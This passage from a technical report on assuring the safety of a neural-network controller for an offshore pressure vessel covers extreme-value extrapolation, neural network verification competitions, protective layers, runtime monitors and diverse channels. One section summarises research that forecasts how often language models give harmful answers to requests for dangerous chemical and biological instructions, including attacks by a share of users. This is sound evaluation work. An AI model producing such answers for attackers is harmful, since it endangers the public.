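Formal guarantees need careful reading for the same reason. Wang and colleagues prove that, with 95% confidence, their estimate is at most 20 times the true probability, even if the engineer stops early. The guarantee does not limit how far the estimate may fall below the true probability, and underestimation is the dangerous error. Most rare-event methods report only an estimate, or an interval that is accurate for very large samples. Ray and Thakkar point out that such an interval becomes invalid if the engineer watches it shrink and stops when it looks narrow enough.

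### Extrapolating from near misses

Engineers can use extreme value theory to estimate the probability of events more severe than any in their data. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in large samples follow one of three families of distribution. In the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the probability of exceeding a level falls along a straight line as the level rises. Engineers can fit this line to data on near misses and extend it to estimate the probability of an accident.

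Suppose the platform's pressure peaks above 76 bar ten times a year, above 78 bar once a year and above 80 bar once in ten years. Each additional 2 bar divides the frequency by ten. If the vessel ruptures at 90 bar, extrapolating this trend gives a rupture frequency of once in a million years, a tenth of the company's limit.

The prediction depends on the line staying straight while the frequency falls by another factor of 100,000. If the gas outlet valve is fully open at 80 bar, higher pressures become easier to reach. If it then takes 4 bar instead of 2 to divide the frequency by ten, ruptures would occur about once in 3,200 years. Thirty years of records would contain about three peaks above 80 bar, far too few to show the change. The frozen sensor that causes a rupture without warning would leave no near misses in the records.

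The best recent test of such extrapolation comes from language models, which developers may test on a few hundred or a few thousand queries before users send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to forecast from a small sample how dangerous the worst of many queries would be. Because a model's answers vary at random, a query it refuses once might still produce a harmful answer in one attempt out of a million. The paper calculates the probability p of a harmful answer for each sampled query and converts it to a score, −log(−log p). It then plots the logarithm of the share of queries above each score, fits a straight line to the ten highest scores and extends the line.

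In the first test, they asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. Some were far off, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of 50. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

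The assumption about the tail greatly affects the accuracy of a forecast. Jones and colleagues also forecast how many queries would produce a revealing keyword with a probability above a set threshold, in cases where no query in the sample did. The straight-line method was wrong by a factor of about six or seven on average. A bell curve can fit most of the data well and still fit the tail very badly, and a method that fitted one to all the scores was wrong by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000.

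In the experiments, forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries with "only slightly more extrapolation". That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, twice the range they checked. They also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the sample, and note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

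Wang and colleagues estimated a related quantity, the probability of a harmful answer when a small share of users attack the model. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and the event became rare only when this rate was multiplied by an assumed share of attackers, such as 1 in 1,000. The results therefore don't show whether the method can estimate the probability of a failure that is rare without this multiplication. The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were themselves uncertain by about ±28%. When the style of attack changed, the old calibration gave an error of about 42% until the researchers refitted it on new data.

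The platform's network always gives the same output for the same input, so an engineer cannot extract a probability from each input as Jones and colleagues did, and would have to extrapolate from a physical quantity such as peak pressure. Their results suggest that even a good extrapolation over two or three orders of magnitude can be wrong by a factor of ten. An error that large could determine whether the platform meets its limit or far exceeds it.

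### From the simulator to the plant

The company doesn't have to model the network, because it can run the real one. But it has to model the wells, the vessel, the valves, the sensors and the crew, and all the methods above estimate a probability in that model. If foam, sticking valves or anything else outside the model could cause a rupture in 1 year in 1,000, the cautious total is

0.00001 + 0.001 = 0.00101

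A simulated 1 in 100,000 then supports a claim of only about 1 in 1,000.

Dietrich and colleagues give an example of how much one wrong parameter can matter. They took a set of starting speeds and distances from which a following car should always avoid hitting the car in front, assuming that it can brake at 8 metres per second squared. When they simulated braking at 3 instead, the car crashed from 0.845% of those starting points. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure of the stronger braking and thinks the weaker value is the only alternative. The 1% chance of weaker braking adds about 8 crashes per 100,000 starts to her estimate. To get this below 1 in 100,000, she would have to be about 99.9% sure of the stronger braking.

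Dietrich and colleagues note that an engineer can account for known uncertainties by including the uncertain parameters in the starting conditions, so that the simulator draws new values for each run. The estimate then reflects her uncertainty about the braking, or about how much a valve on the platform sticks. If she cannot justify a distribution for a parameter, she can run the simulator across its plausible range and report the highest estimate. Neither method covers an effect that nobody thought to include.

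The company can look for such effects by replaying recorded disturbances and comparing the simulated pressures with the measured ones. If large slugs arrive once a year and the simulator reproduces all thirty on record, the 3/n rule again applies, and the company can say with 95% confidence only that the simulator gets fewer than about 1 slug in 10 wrong. Many errors would be harmless, but the company cannot tell from the records how many.

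Deliberate experiments provide information that the records lack. The company can predict how the real platform will respond when a valve is briefly closed or a sensor signal is frozen, then run the experiment and check the prediction. It cannot push the vessel close to rupture, so it needs a test rig for the higher pressures and an argument that the rig behaves like the platform. A second simulator, built by another team, can also reveal errors, because at least one of the two must be wrong if they disagree. They may still agree because both rest on the same mistaken physics.

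Rare-event sampling makes validation more important because it moves most of the runs into extreme conditions, where the company has the fewest measurements. An engineer can rerun the simulated ruptures in a more detailed model and discard those that are artefacts. This corrects an estimate that is too high, but it doesn't account for ruptures that the simpler model never produced.

If the company trained the network in the same simulator, training will have rewarded whatever worked there, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. For example, if the simulated valve closes faster than the real one, the network may learn to wait too long before closing it, and every test in that simulator will show that waiting is safe. The company should therefore test the network in a simulator it was not trained in, and check the valve's speed on the platform itself.

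## Mathematical proof about neural networks in control loops

Each simulation run tests one set of conditions, so a dangerous combination that no run contains goes unnoticed. A mathematical proof can cover every combination within a range. Neural network verifiers are programs that search for such proofs. An engineer gives the verifier a trained network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. The verifier then proves that the property holds for every input in the set, returns a counterexample (an input for which the property fails), or runs out of time without an answer.

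### How a verifier bounds an output

Suppose the company wants proof that the gas valve is always at least 40% open when the pressure is 4 to 8 bar above its target. To keep the arithmetic short, let the network have one input, x, the pressure above target in bar, and three neurons:

a = max(0, x − 2)

b = max(0, x − 5)

y = 10a − 5b + 30

The output y is the valve opening in per cent. The max operation, called a ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and is common in real networks.

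The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges through the network one layer at a time. If x is between 4 and 8, then a is between 2 and 6, and b is between 0 and 3. The lowest possible y combines the lowest a with the highest b:

10 × 2 − 5 × 3 + 30 = 35

This guarantees only that the valve is at least 35% open, so the verifier has not yet proved the property. But the bound is too low, because a is 2 only when x is 4, and b is 3 only when x is 8. The valve is always between 50% and 75% open.

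The verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the range. For x between 4 and 6, the same calculation gives a valve opening of at least 45%, and for x between 6 and 8 at least 55%. Both are above 40%, which completes the proof. This method, called branch and bound, keeps splitting until it has proved every piece or found a counterexample. If the company had required an opening of at least 55%, the verifier could have returned x = 4 as a counterexample, because the valve is only 50% open there.

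A better bound can make splitting unnecessary. Over this range, a is exactly x − 2, and b never rises above the straight line 0.75(x − 4). Therefore

y ≥ 10(x − 2) − 5 × 0.75(x − 4) + 30 = 6.25x + 25

The right-hand side is lowest at x = 4, where it equals 50. The best current verifiers combine linear bounds like this one with branch and bound, and run both on graphics processors. They need good bounds because every ReLU whose input can be positive or negative has two cases. A network with 300 such neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, about 10⁹⁰.

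### What verifiers can now prove

The classic test is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and takes five numbers describing the state of the aircraft as input. Researchers check four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, which makes 186 checks. In the original work, some of these took days and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools completed all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per check. The tools proved the property in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47, so a completed check can mean that the network lacks the property.

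VNN-COMP, an annual contest for tools that verify neural networks, is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. In 2026 there were 11 teams and 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 checks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, resolved 3,164 of these (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

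| Task | Parameters in the network | Proofs | Counterexamples | No correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power-grid operation | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Remaining life of machine parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Stability of a small drone | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Image recognition, VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
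| Image recognition, small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Whether a proof is possible depends on a network's internal operations and the set of inputs the proof must cover, as well as on the network's size. The tool proved every property of the largest network, but failed on more than a third of those for transformers about 2,000 times smaller, whose internal operations are harder to bound. The checks on VGGNet16 cover only small changes to particular photographs, so they support a far weaker claim than one about everything a camera might see.

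The power-grid benchmark is closer to an industrial plant. Grid operators solve an optimisation problem to decide how much each generator should produce, and a neural network can predict the solution from the electrical loads. The verifier checks whether any loads close to a case with a known valid solution can make the prediction break the limits on power balance, line flows, generator output or voltage by more than a set tolerance. The benchmark includes only load ranges and tolerances for which a simple automated search found no violation, yet the winning tool found six. However, the proofs cover single predictions, and the benchmark's changes to the loads do not exactly match physical laws.

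Collins Aerospace supplied the networks, which estimate how long a part such as a bearing or a hydraulic pump will last. Some of the checks test whether the estimate stays within bounds when 2 to 16 of the sensor readings change by 5% to 40%. Seven tools gave correct results on all 62 checks. An oil company could use the same kind of proof for a network that schedules valve maintenance.

### Closing the loop

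Each valve position the network sets changes the pressure it receives as its next input, so a proof about a single position does not show that the vessel is safe. Closed-loop verification therefore combines the network with a model of the process. It starts from a set of possible states, calculates the set of all states the plant could reach one step later, and repeats this up to a time horizon. The plant is safe over that horizon if none of these sets contains an unsafe state.

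Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one step as

next state = state + (process change + effect of the network's output + disturbance) × time step

The disturbance can take any value in a stated set, so the engineer needs no probabilities for the values inside it.

For the three-neuron network, suppose inflow raises the pressure by 1.5 to 2.5 bar a minute, and each per cent of valve opening lowers it by 0.05 bar a minute. The network sets the valve once a minute, and the pressure must stay less than 10 bar above target. The table gives the highest pressure that could occur when the starting pressure is anywhere between 4 and 8 bar.

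| Minute | Network and process analysed together | Network and process bounded separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 bar | 8 bar |
| 1 | 6.75 bar | 8 bar |
| 2 | 5.8 bar | 9 bar |
| 3 | 5.1 bar | 10 bar |

The separate analysis combines the highest pressure with the smallest valve opening in the range, although the network never outputs that opening at that pressure. The error grows with each step, and after three minutes the analysis can no longer rule out an unsafe state that the plant cannot reach.

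Analysing everything together avoids this error but takes far more computation. Akinwande and colleagues call scalability "the central obstacle", because tools cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear processes found in autonomous vehicles and robots. Methods that encode the network and the process as one optimisation problem do not scale to large networks, and faster methods give bounds that are too loose. Their tool splits both the network's neurons and the bounds on the process, and they say it improves significantly on earlier tools.

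Research on closed loops also has a competition, the ARCH-COMP category for neural networks that control physical systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest round. The competition is smaller than the one for single networks, with five tools working on 12 benchmarks in 2025.

A proof that covers a few minutes of operation is of limited use on a platform that runs for thirty years. The engineer can sometimes remove the time limit by finding a set of states that the plant never leaves. In the example, any pressure between 2 and 8 bar above target leads to one between 2 and 6.75 bar above target a minute later. The pressure therefore stays between 2 and 8 bar above target at every step for as long as the assumptions hold. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests tools on similar proofs for small control tasks with two to six state variables. The best tools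 proved six of its 12 networks safe and found counterexamples for the other six.

The example describes the pressure only once a minute, so it could miss a dangerous peak in between. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) addresses this by studying networks that act continuously. The company could also calculate how far the pressure can rise within a minute and leave that much margin below the limit.

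### The risk that remains after a proof

Inside its assumptions, a correct proof reduces the probability of failure to zero. It gives no information about what happens outside them, so a cautious assessor counts every broken assumption as a rupture:

probability of rupture ≤ probability that conditions leave the proved range + probability that equipment breaks its assumed limits + probability that the model, the property or the proof is wrong

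This sum can be much easier to estimate than the network's own failure rate. In the example, the pressure stays at or below 8 bar as long as inflow adds no more than 3.75 bar a minute, the rate at which the valve removes pressure at 8 bar. The company then has to estimate how often inflow exceeds that rate, which it can do by studying the wells without the network. It no longer needs to know how often each condition inside the range occurs. But inflows above 3.75 bar a minute may still be too rare for the company to estimate their frequency from thirty years of records.

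Sensor faults can be a large part of the remaining risk. Suppose the real network reads three pressure sensors, each of which drifts as often as in the earlier example, once in 50 years for a tenth of a year. A proof that assumes three correct readings loses its validity about once in 17 years. The company could instead ask for a proof that holds even if any one sensor gives an arbitrary reading. This fails only when two sensors are faulty together:

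3 pairs × 2 × (1/50) × (0.1/50) = 0.00024 per year

That is about once in 4,200 years, a 250-fold improvement but still 24 times the platform's limit. The figure is valid only if the sensors fail independently, and sand from the wells could make them fail together. The verifier also has to cover a much larger set of inputs, and the network may not have the property for all of them.

Cameras are harder to include because nobody can write down the set of images that a camera might produce. For an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, researchers replaced the camera with a second neural network, which generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine tools completed all 60 checks on this combination, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. The proofs apply only to images that the generator can produce, so they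 don't cover images taken through a dirty lens if the generator never produces any.

A proof about a control loop also applies only to the process model it uses. In the drone benchmark, a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's motion replaces the physical equations, so the proofs apply to that network. An engineer who can bound the difference between the model and the real process can add that bound to the disturbance and repeat the proof. Finding a reliable bound requires the same experiments as validating a simulator.

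The property being proved may omit a hazard. For example, a network might keep the pressure low by opening the liquid outlet so far that the vessel drains and high-pressure gas escapes into equipment downstream. A proof that the pressure stays low would still be correct. The company needs a list of every dangerous state, and a verifier cannot detect that one is missing. Current tools can also express only a limited range of properties, which *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists as an open problem.

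Finally, the proof itself may be wrong, because verifiers contain bugs. In VNN-COMP 2026, the organisers rejected 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. They accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, so some false proofs may have gone unnoticed. One tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer checks, although the overall winner managed only 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal errors in verifiers.

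Vibecheck, the tool in second place, claimed 1,947 proofs, and nobody showed any of them to be false. Even if the checks were a random sample and the competition exposed every false proof, we could conclude from the 3/n rule only that fewer than about 1 in 650 of its proofs are false. A false proof does not mean that the network is dangerous, but an uncertainty of 1 in 650 is too large to ignore when the limit is 1 in 100,000. It would be better for the verifier to write out its proof so that a small, separate program can check it. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal for the competition.

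Many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, but the computer on the platform rounds its results, so a property that holds by only a small margin in the proof might fail in use. The company can guard against this by proving a slightly stricter property than it needs.

### Large networks and world models

Winther and Fredriksen dismiss formal verification of deep networks with large numbers of parameters as "not a practical reality". VNN-COMP results show that some large networks can be verified, but the dismissal remains fair for the claims that a plant would need to prove about a large network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) also describes severe difficulties in verifying large general-purpose models directly. It proposes using such models to help write specifications and build explicit models of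 the surroundings, and reserving proof for parts whose correct behaviour can be defined.

More ambitiously, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees by combining a safety specification, a verifier and a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. The world model can include probabilities for faults and disturbances, so the guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop this idea.

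This is closer to Winther and Fredriksen's view than it seems, because the proof need not cover a large network's inner workings. A large model could design a small controller and write a proof about it, which a simple program could check. AI can already do some of the labour. Vibecheck's developers, for example, built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

It is harder to show that the world model is right. As with a simulator, the company has to add its doubt about the model to the probability the model gives. Zheng and colleagues warn that the effects of sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions carry over into any world model built from a network's perceptions. A separator is a favourable case because its physics is well understood and it has few moving parts, but the company would still need strong evidence about slugs, foam and sticking valves before it could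 rely on a guarantee of 1 in 100,000.

The company can at least choose a network that is easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues report results for two image classifiers trained with verification in mind. The wider one labelled 85.4% of test images correctly, and the narrower one 83.5%. But the verifier could prove that the label was correct and stayed the same under small changes to the image for 66.0% of images with the narrower network and only 60.3% with the wider one. It also ran out of time more than twice as often on the wider network. For a controller that reads a few sensors, giving up a little performance for a stronger proof may be worthwhile.

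## Independent protective layers around the AI

All the evidence so far concerns how often the network fails, or whether it can fail under stated conditions. The company can also accept that the network will sometimes fail, and install simpler equipment to stop a failure from causing a rupture. Safety engineers call each of these measures a protective layer or barrier, whether it is a device or a person. Norway's offshore regulations are based on this strategy.

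### The case for letting the AI fail

Winther and Fredriksen, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, distinguish safe AI from the safe use of AI. To make an AI component safe, a developer must either use a model that engineers can analyse or block every output that a simpler program cannot approve. Either restriction removes some of the benefit of AI. If the plant already has an independent safety function, a bad command from the AI leads only to an unwanted shutdown. Using AI then becomes "a reliability problem, not a safety problem", and a company needs much less evidence about unwanted shutdowns than about explosions. The AI can be a black box and even keep learning while it runs, because the safety function does not depend on how the AI works.

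DNV reaches a similar conclusion from the practice of the petroleum industry. Markussen and colleagues list four ways to manage the risk from software:

- an independent control function that takes over
- an independent safety function that shuts the process down
- restrictions on the operation, such as keeping people out of a danger zone
- a control function developed to a high level of integrity.

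Aircraft and railway suppliers typically use the last of these and spread its high cost over many identical systems. For AI, DNV considers the other three "a far easier way to manage AI-related risk" in many cases.

The argument is simplest when a safety function acts automatically on its own measurements. If limits on pressure, temperature and load fully describe the safe states of a process, any command that pushes the process past them triggers a shutdown. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls a region of safe operation a viability domain. A few external measurements can be enough to monitor it, such as flows, temperatures, pressures and nuclear activity for a nuclear reactor, without a detailed model of the core. The paper recommends a simple, highly assured guard wherever a good answer is hard to produce but easy to check. The separator fits that description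 because its pressure is easy to check.

### Multiplying the layers

Suppose the platform has a trip, a device that closes the inflow when the pressure reaches 80 bar. Its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 1 in 1,000, on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. If the trip fails, an alarm sounds and an operator has to start a separate emergency shutdown. The frequency of ruptures is the frequency of dangerous network failures multiplied by the PFD of each layer:

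0.1 per year × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.00001 per year

This is exactly the company's limit of 1 in 100,000, with no margin for other causes of rupture.

Both values of 0.1 come from limits on the credit a company may claim. The network is a control function without a SIL, so the company may claim a rate no lower than about 0.1 per year, and the true rate may be higher. This limit stops the company from using an optimistic estimate for the control function in place of a protective layer.

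Safety standards recommend a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for a barrier that a person has to activate. Markussen and colleagues point out that such a barrier lowers an event by only one frequency band in their example risk matrix. The operator has to notice the problem, understand it and act in time. If the network has shut the gas outlet and the inflow adds 2.5 bar a minute, the pressure rises from 80 bar to the rupture pressure of 90 bar in four minutes.

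This approach lets the company test each factor separately. By the 3/n rule, 30 plant-years without a dangerous failure support the figure for the network, 3,000 failure-free demands support the figure for the trip, and 30 successful drills support the figure for the operator. Showing 1 in 100,000 for the network alone would take 300,000 plant-years. If the company is 95% sure of each figure, it can be at least 85% sure that all three are right. But multiplying the figures is valid only if the trip works as well on the network's failures as it did in its tests, and the operator works as well when the trip has failed as in the drills. Separate tests cannot show that these conditions hold.

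### How the sum fails

The table shows how the result changes when one or two assumptions are wrong.

| Change to the example | Ruptures per 100,000 years |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| The network needs the trip once a year | 10 |
| The trip cannot detect 1% of the network's dangerous states | 11 |
| The trip cannot detect 1%, and the operator misses the same 1% | 101 |
| Half of the trip's failures are a stuck valve that the operator also needs | 5.5 |
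| The company tests the trip half as often | 2 |

Winther and Fredriksen say that with an independent safety function in place, "safety will be as before". This is true only if the AI places no more demands on it than the old controller did. A company might regard one shutdown a year as a nuisance and overlook that ruptures have become ten times as likely. Training can make demands more frequent if it rewards high production close to the pressure limit, so DNV advises training the AI to stay away from the limits that trigger the safety function.

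The AI may also place new kinds of demands on the protective layers. For example, a pressure trip that has worked reliably when pressure rose slowly may react too late when a neural network closes the outlet abruptly.

The calculation for undetectable states is

0.1 × (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1) × 0.1 = 0.00011 per year

A trip can miss a dangerous state if it measures the wrong quantity. Adelard notes that AI components can be unusually sensitive to noise in their inputs, which may make a controlled quantity oscillate. If the pressure swings thousands of times without reaching 80 bar, it could crack a weld, and the vessel could then rupture at a pressure too low to activate the trip. Such cases must make up no more than 1 in 10,000 of the network's dangerous states to stay within a tenth of the company's limit.

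No company will see enough dangerous failures to measure a share that small. Engineers instead have to list the ways the vessel can rupture and check that some layer detects each one. Mistakes in this kind of analysis are a well-known cause of accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby report that inadequate safety requirements have caused accidents of modern aircraft, but that no such accident has come from a failure to build the software to its specification. In the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

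### Shared sensors and slow drift

Layers also fail together when they share equipment, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose the network, the trip and the operator's display all use one pressure sensor, and it slowly begins to read too low. The network closes the gas outlet a little to bring the reading back to its target, which raises the true pressure. The trip does nothing because it receives a normal reading, and the operator sees the same reading.

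In the earlier examples, a sensor drifts once in 50 years. If one drift in a hundred became large enough to rupture the vessel, the vessel would rupture once in 5,000 years, which is twenty times the limit. Improving the network or the trip's logic would not change this rate. A separate sensor for the trip would help, and so would a mechanical relief valve, which the pressure itself pushes open. If the relief valve fails once in 100 demands, ruptures from this cause fall to once in 500,000 years.

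Process conditions can also drift away from the network's training data, which may gradually increase the number of demands. Markussen and colleagues warn that people have trouble spotting small deviations from normal operation, which is a problem when a plant runs close to its safe limits.

Other connections are easy to overlook. An override button is not an independent barrier if its software runs on the same hardware as the AI. AI used for maintenance can weaken a layer it never interacts with, because a company may cite the AI's continuous monitoring as a reason to test equipment less often. The last row of the table shows the effect of less frequent testing.

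Designers sometimes introduce a dependence on purpose, to avoid false alarms. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005 although it had plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers controlled the transfer of fuel, and the aircraft used whichever one it rated as healthier. That computer gave correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could warn of low fuel, but the warning system ignored it unless both computers had failed. This rule made the independent measurement depend on the system it was supposed to check. Littlewood and Rushby think the rule was likely meant to suppress false warnings.

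### Processes that cannot simply stop

Shutting off the inflow makes the separator safe, but some processes have no safe state. On floating drilling rigs, a computer runs the thrusters to hold the rig above the well, which is called dynamic positioning, and other systems pump ballast water between tanks to keep the rig stable. Markussen and colleagues explain that stopping these functions is itself dangerous, so an independent control function usually has to take over.

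Suppose a network that positions a rig fails dangerously once in ten years, the switch to a backup fails 1 time in 100, and the backup has to hold the rig for a day while the crew disconnects from the well. A backup that fails once in ten years has about a 0.00027 chance of failing on any given day. The rig then loses its position at a rate of

0.1 × (0.01 + 0.00027) ≈ 0.001 per year

Almost all of this comes from the switch, so the backup would need very little reliability if its failures were independent of the network's. But a storm may cause the network to fail, and the backup then has to take over in the same storm. If the backup fails in 1 storm out of 20, the rig loses its position about once in 170 years instead of once in 1,000.

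In some cases no device can detect that the control function has gone wrong, so an operator has to recognise the problem, start the backup and perhaps steer by hand. According to DNV, increasing automation is moving the industry towards functions that have to work correctly all the time, as in aviation. A company that relies on such a function needs a reliability figure for the control function itself, and so faces the difficulties described in the earlier sections.

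Keeping people away from the danger protects them even when nothing detects the failure. If a platform has a crew aboard only a tenth of the time, and ruptures are equally likely whether or not the crew is there, fatal ruptures are ten times rarer than on a platform that is always crewed. The benefit is smaller if crews come aboard mainly for maintenance and restarts, when accidents may be more likely.

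### Runtime monitors and backup controllers

A runtime monitor watches the AI or the process during operation and can hand control to a simpler system. Winther and Fredriksen propose using one when a company replaces an existing controller with AI, and keeping the old controller in place. In every control cycle, the monitor reads the sensors and selects which of the two will command the valves in the next cycle. It bases this choice on the state of the plant rather than the AI's commands, so it can let the AI follow an unusual but successful strategy until the last safe moment.

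The last safe moment depends on how fast the process moves. Suppose the network has closed the gas outlet and the inflow adds 2.5 bar a minute. The monitor checks the pressure once a minute, and the old controller needs another minute to open the outlet far enough to balance the inflow. The pressure may be just under the monitor's threshold at one check and 2.5 bar higher at the next. It then rises by another 1.25 bar while the valve opens steadily. To keep the pressure below 80 bar, the monitor has to intervene at

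80 − 2.5 − 1.25 = 76.25 bar

At the pressure-peak frequencies assumed earlier for extrapolation, the monitor would intervene seven or eight times a year. A monitor that checks every second could wait until the pressure reached 78.7 bar, so it would intervene about once every two years.

On a platform with a separate trip, such a monitor fixes the weakness in the claim that safety is unchanged. If the network would otherwise cause one demand on the trip per year, and the monitor and old controller handle nine out of ten of these cases, the rate falls back to one demand every ten years.

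Without a separate trip, the monitor and the old controller must prevent the accident themselves. Winther and Fredriksen say the company must then justify three claims: the monitor hands over control before the plant becomes unsafe, the old controller can keep the plant safe from that point, and neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the old controller. They consider this arrangement viable in many situations but prefer a plant with an independent safety function.

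Adelard is less optimistic about backups because often no conventional controller could take over the AI's task, and the monitor has to call a person. The platform is a favourable case because its old controller already works. Even so, the company has to keep that controller tuned as the wells change and test it regularly, because a fault in an idle controller stays hidden, as it does in a shutdown valve.

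Some monitors check the AI's inputs for conditions unlike those in its training data. Research on these monitors is active, but they depend on the same training data as the AI and on the assumption that this data represents the conditions of use. Adelard concludes that companies should not rely heavily on them. Many models also produce a confidence value, which Adelard warns against treating as a probability or using in a reliability calculation.

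Even an accurate detector could be a weak layer. Suppose it recognises 95% of unfamiliar situations and wrongly flags 1% of familiar ones. Missing the other 5% limits its risk reduction factor to 20. If it checks once a minute, it raises more than 5,000 false alarms a year. That is tolerable if each alarm briefly hands control to the old controller. But operators will learn to ignore the alarms if each one calls them and an unfamiliar situation occurs only once a year.

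The company can also limit the AI's commands physically, so that nothing has to detect a failure. If each per cent of valve opening lowers the pressure by 0.05 bar a minute, a mechanical stop that keeps the gas outlet valve at least 50% open ensures that the outlet removes at least 2.5 bar a minute. The network then cannot make the pressure rise as long as the inflow stays within its assumed range. But when the inflow adds only 1.5 bar a minute, the pressure falls by at least 1 bar a minute, and the network cannot hold the pressure at its target.

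Adelard describes this as a general trade-off between tight limits and the benefits of AI. It adds that if every possible output is safe, a random number generator would be safe too. To meet the ALARP rule, the company must also show that using AI is better than using a conventional controller.

### Why two channels can fail together

The company could install two ordinary trips, which engineers call channels, instead of one very reliable one. Either channel can shut the plant down. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, multiplying the two figures gives a 1 in a million chance that both fail on the same demand. This is usually too optimistic because some demands are harder than others.

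Suppose 1 demand in 100 is hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on none of the others. Each then has a PFD of 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Even if the channels fail independently of each other on any given hard demand, the chance that both fail is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

This is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the product of the two PFDs. In general, the probability that both channels fail is

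PFD of A × PFD of B + Cov(θA, θB)

Here θA and θB are the probabilities that channels A and B fail on a particular demand, and the covariance measures how far the same demands are difficult for both. Its value is usually unknown. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, describes an informal way around this. Assessors use pessimistic figures for each channel and hope that the pessimism covers any dependence. In the example, doubling both PFDs gives a product of 4 in a million, which is still 25 times too low.

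Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of a program is the classic evidence that failures of diverse programs can be dependent. Littlewood and Rushby add that this research also shows considerable benefits from diversity on average, although an assessor cannot use it to determine how much a particular pair of programs will gain. They also cite Airbus flight control systems, in which the parts that use diverse software have apparently had no critical failure over a very long time in service.

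Trained models are likely to have the same problem. Records from one platform contain few or no slugs that arrive while a sensor is drifting, so this situation may be hard for any two networks trained on them, even if the networks have different structures. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that combining diverse models makes a system more reliable, but they find it very difficult to say by how much, or to show that any particular combination has a useful benefit.

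There is better reason to expect channels to fail independently when they work on different physical principles. The nuclear industry commonly uses separate channels that measure temperature, pressure and flow. On the platform, a spring-loaded relief valve shares no training data, software or electronic sensor with the network.

### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which an assessor can multiply two probabilities without knowing the covariance. Their work grew out of Sizewell B, where the main protection system contains about 100,000 lines of code and has a much simpler hard-wired backup. Nobody would claim that the main system is free of faults, but the backup is simple enough that it might be, and an assessor can state a probability that it is not.

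Let pA be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. The plant is in danger only if both channels fail. A perfect B never fails, and in the worst case an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The probability that both fail is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.

B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design, the same for every demand. If pA is known, learning that B is imperfect says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The two events are therefore independent, and

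probability that both fail ≤ pA × pB

An assessor does not know pA and pB exactly, and one worry may affect her view of both. For example, if A fails in testing, she may suspect that its designers misunderstood the requirements, which apply to B as well. Littlewood and Rushby collect all such worries in one probability, C, and assume that if they are justified, both channels always fail. The bound becomes

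C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

where PA and PB are her average estimates when there is no shared problem. In their example, C is 1 in 100,000, PA is 1 in 1,000 and PB is 1 in 100. The result is about 2 in 100,000. Improving PB to 1 in 10,000 lowers it only to 1.01 in 100,000, because C remains. British nuclear guidance recommends claiming no less than 1 in 100,000 for common-cause faults, so better channels soon stop helping.

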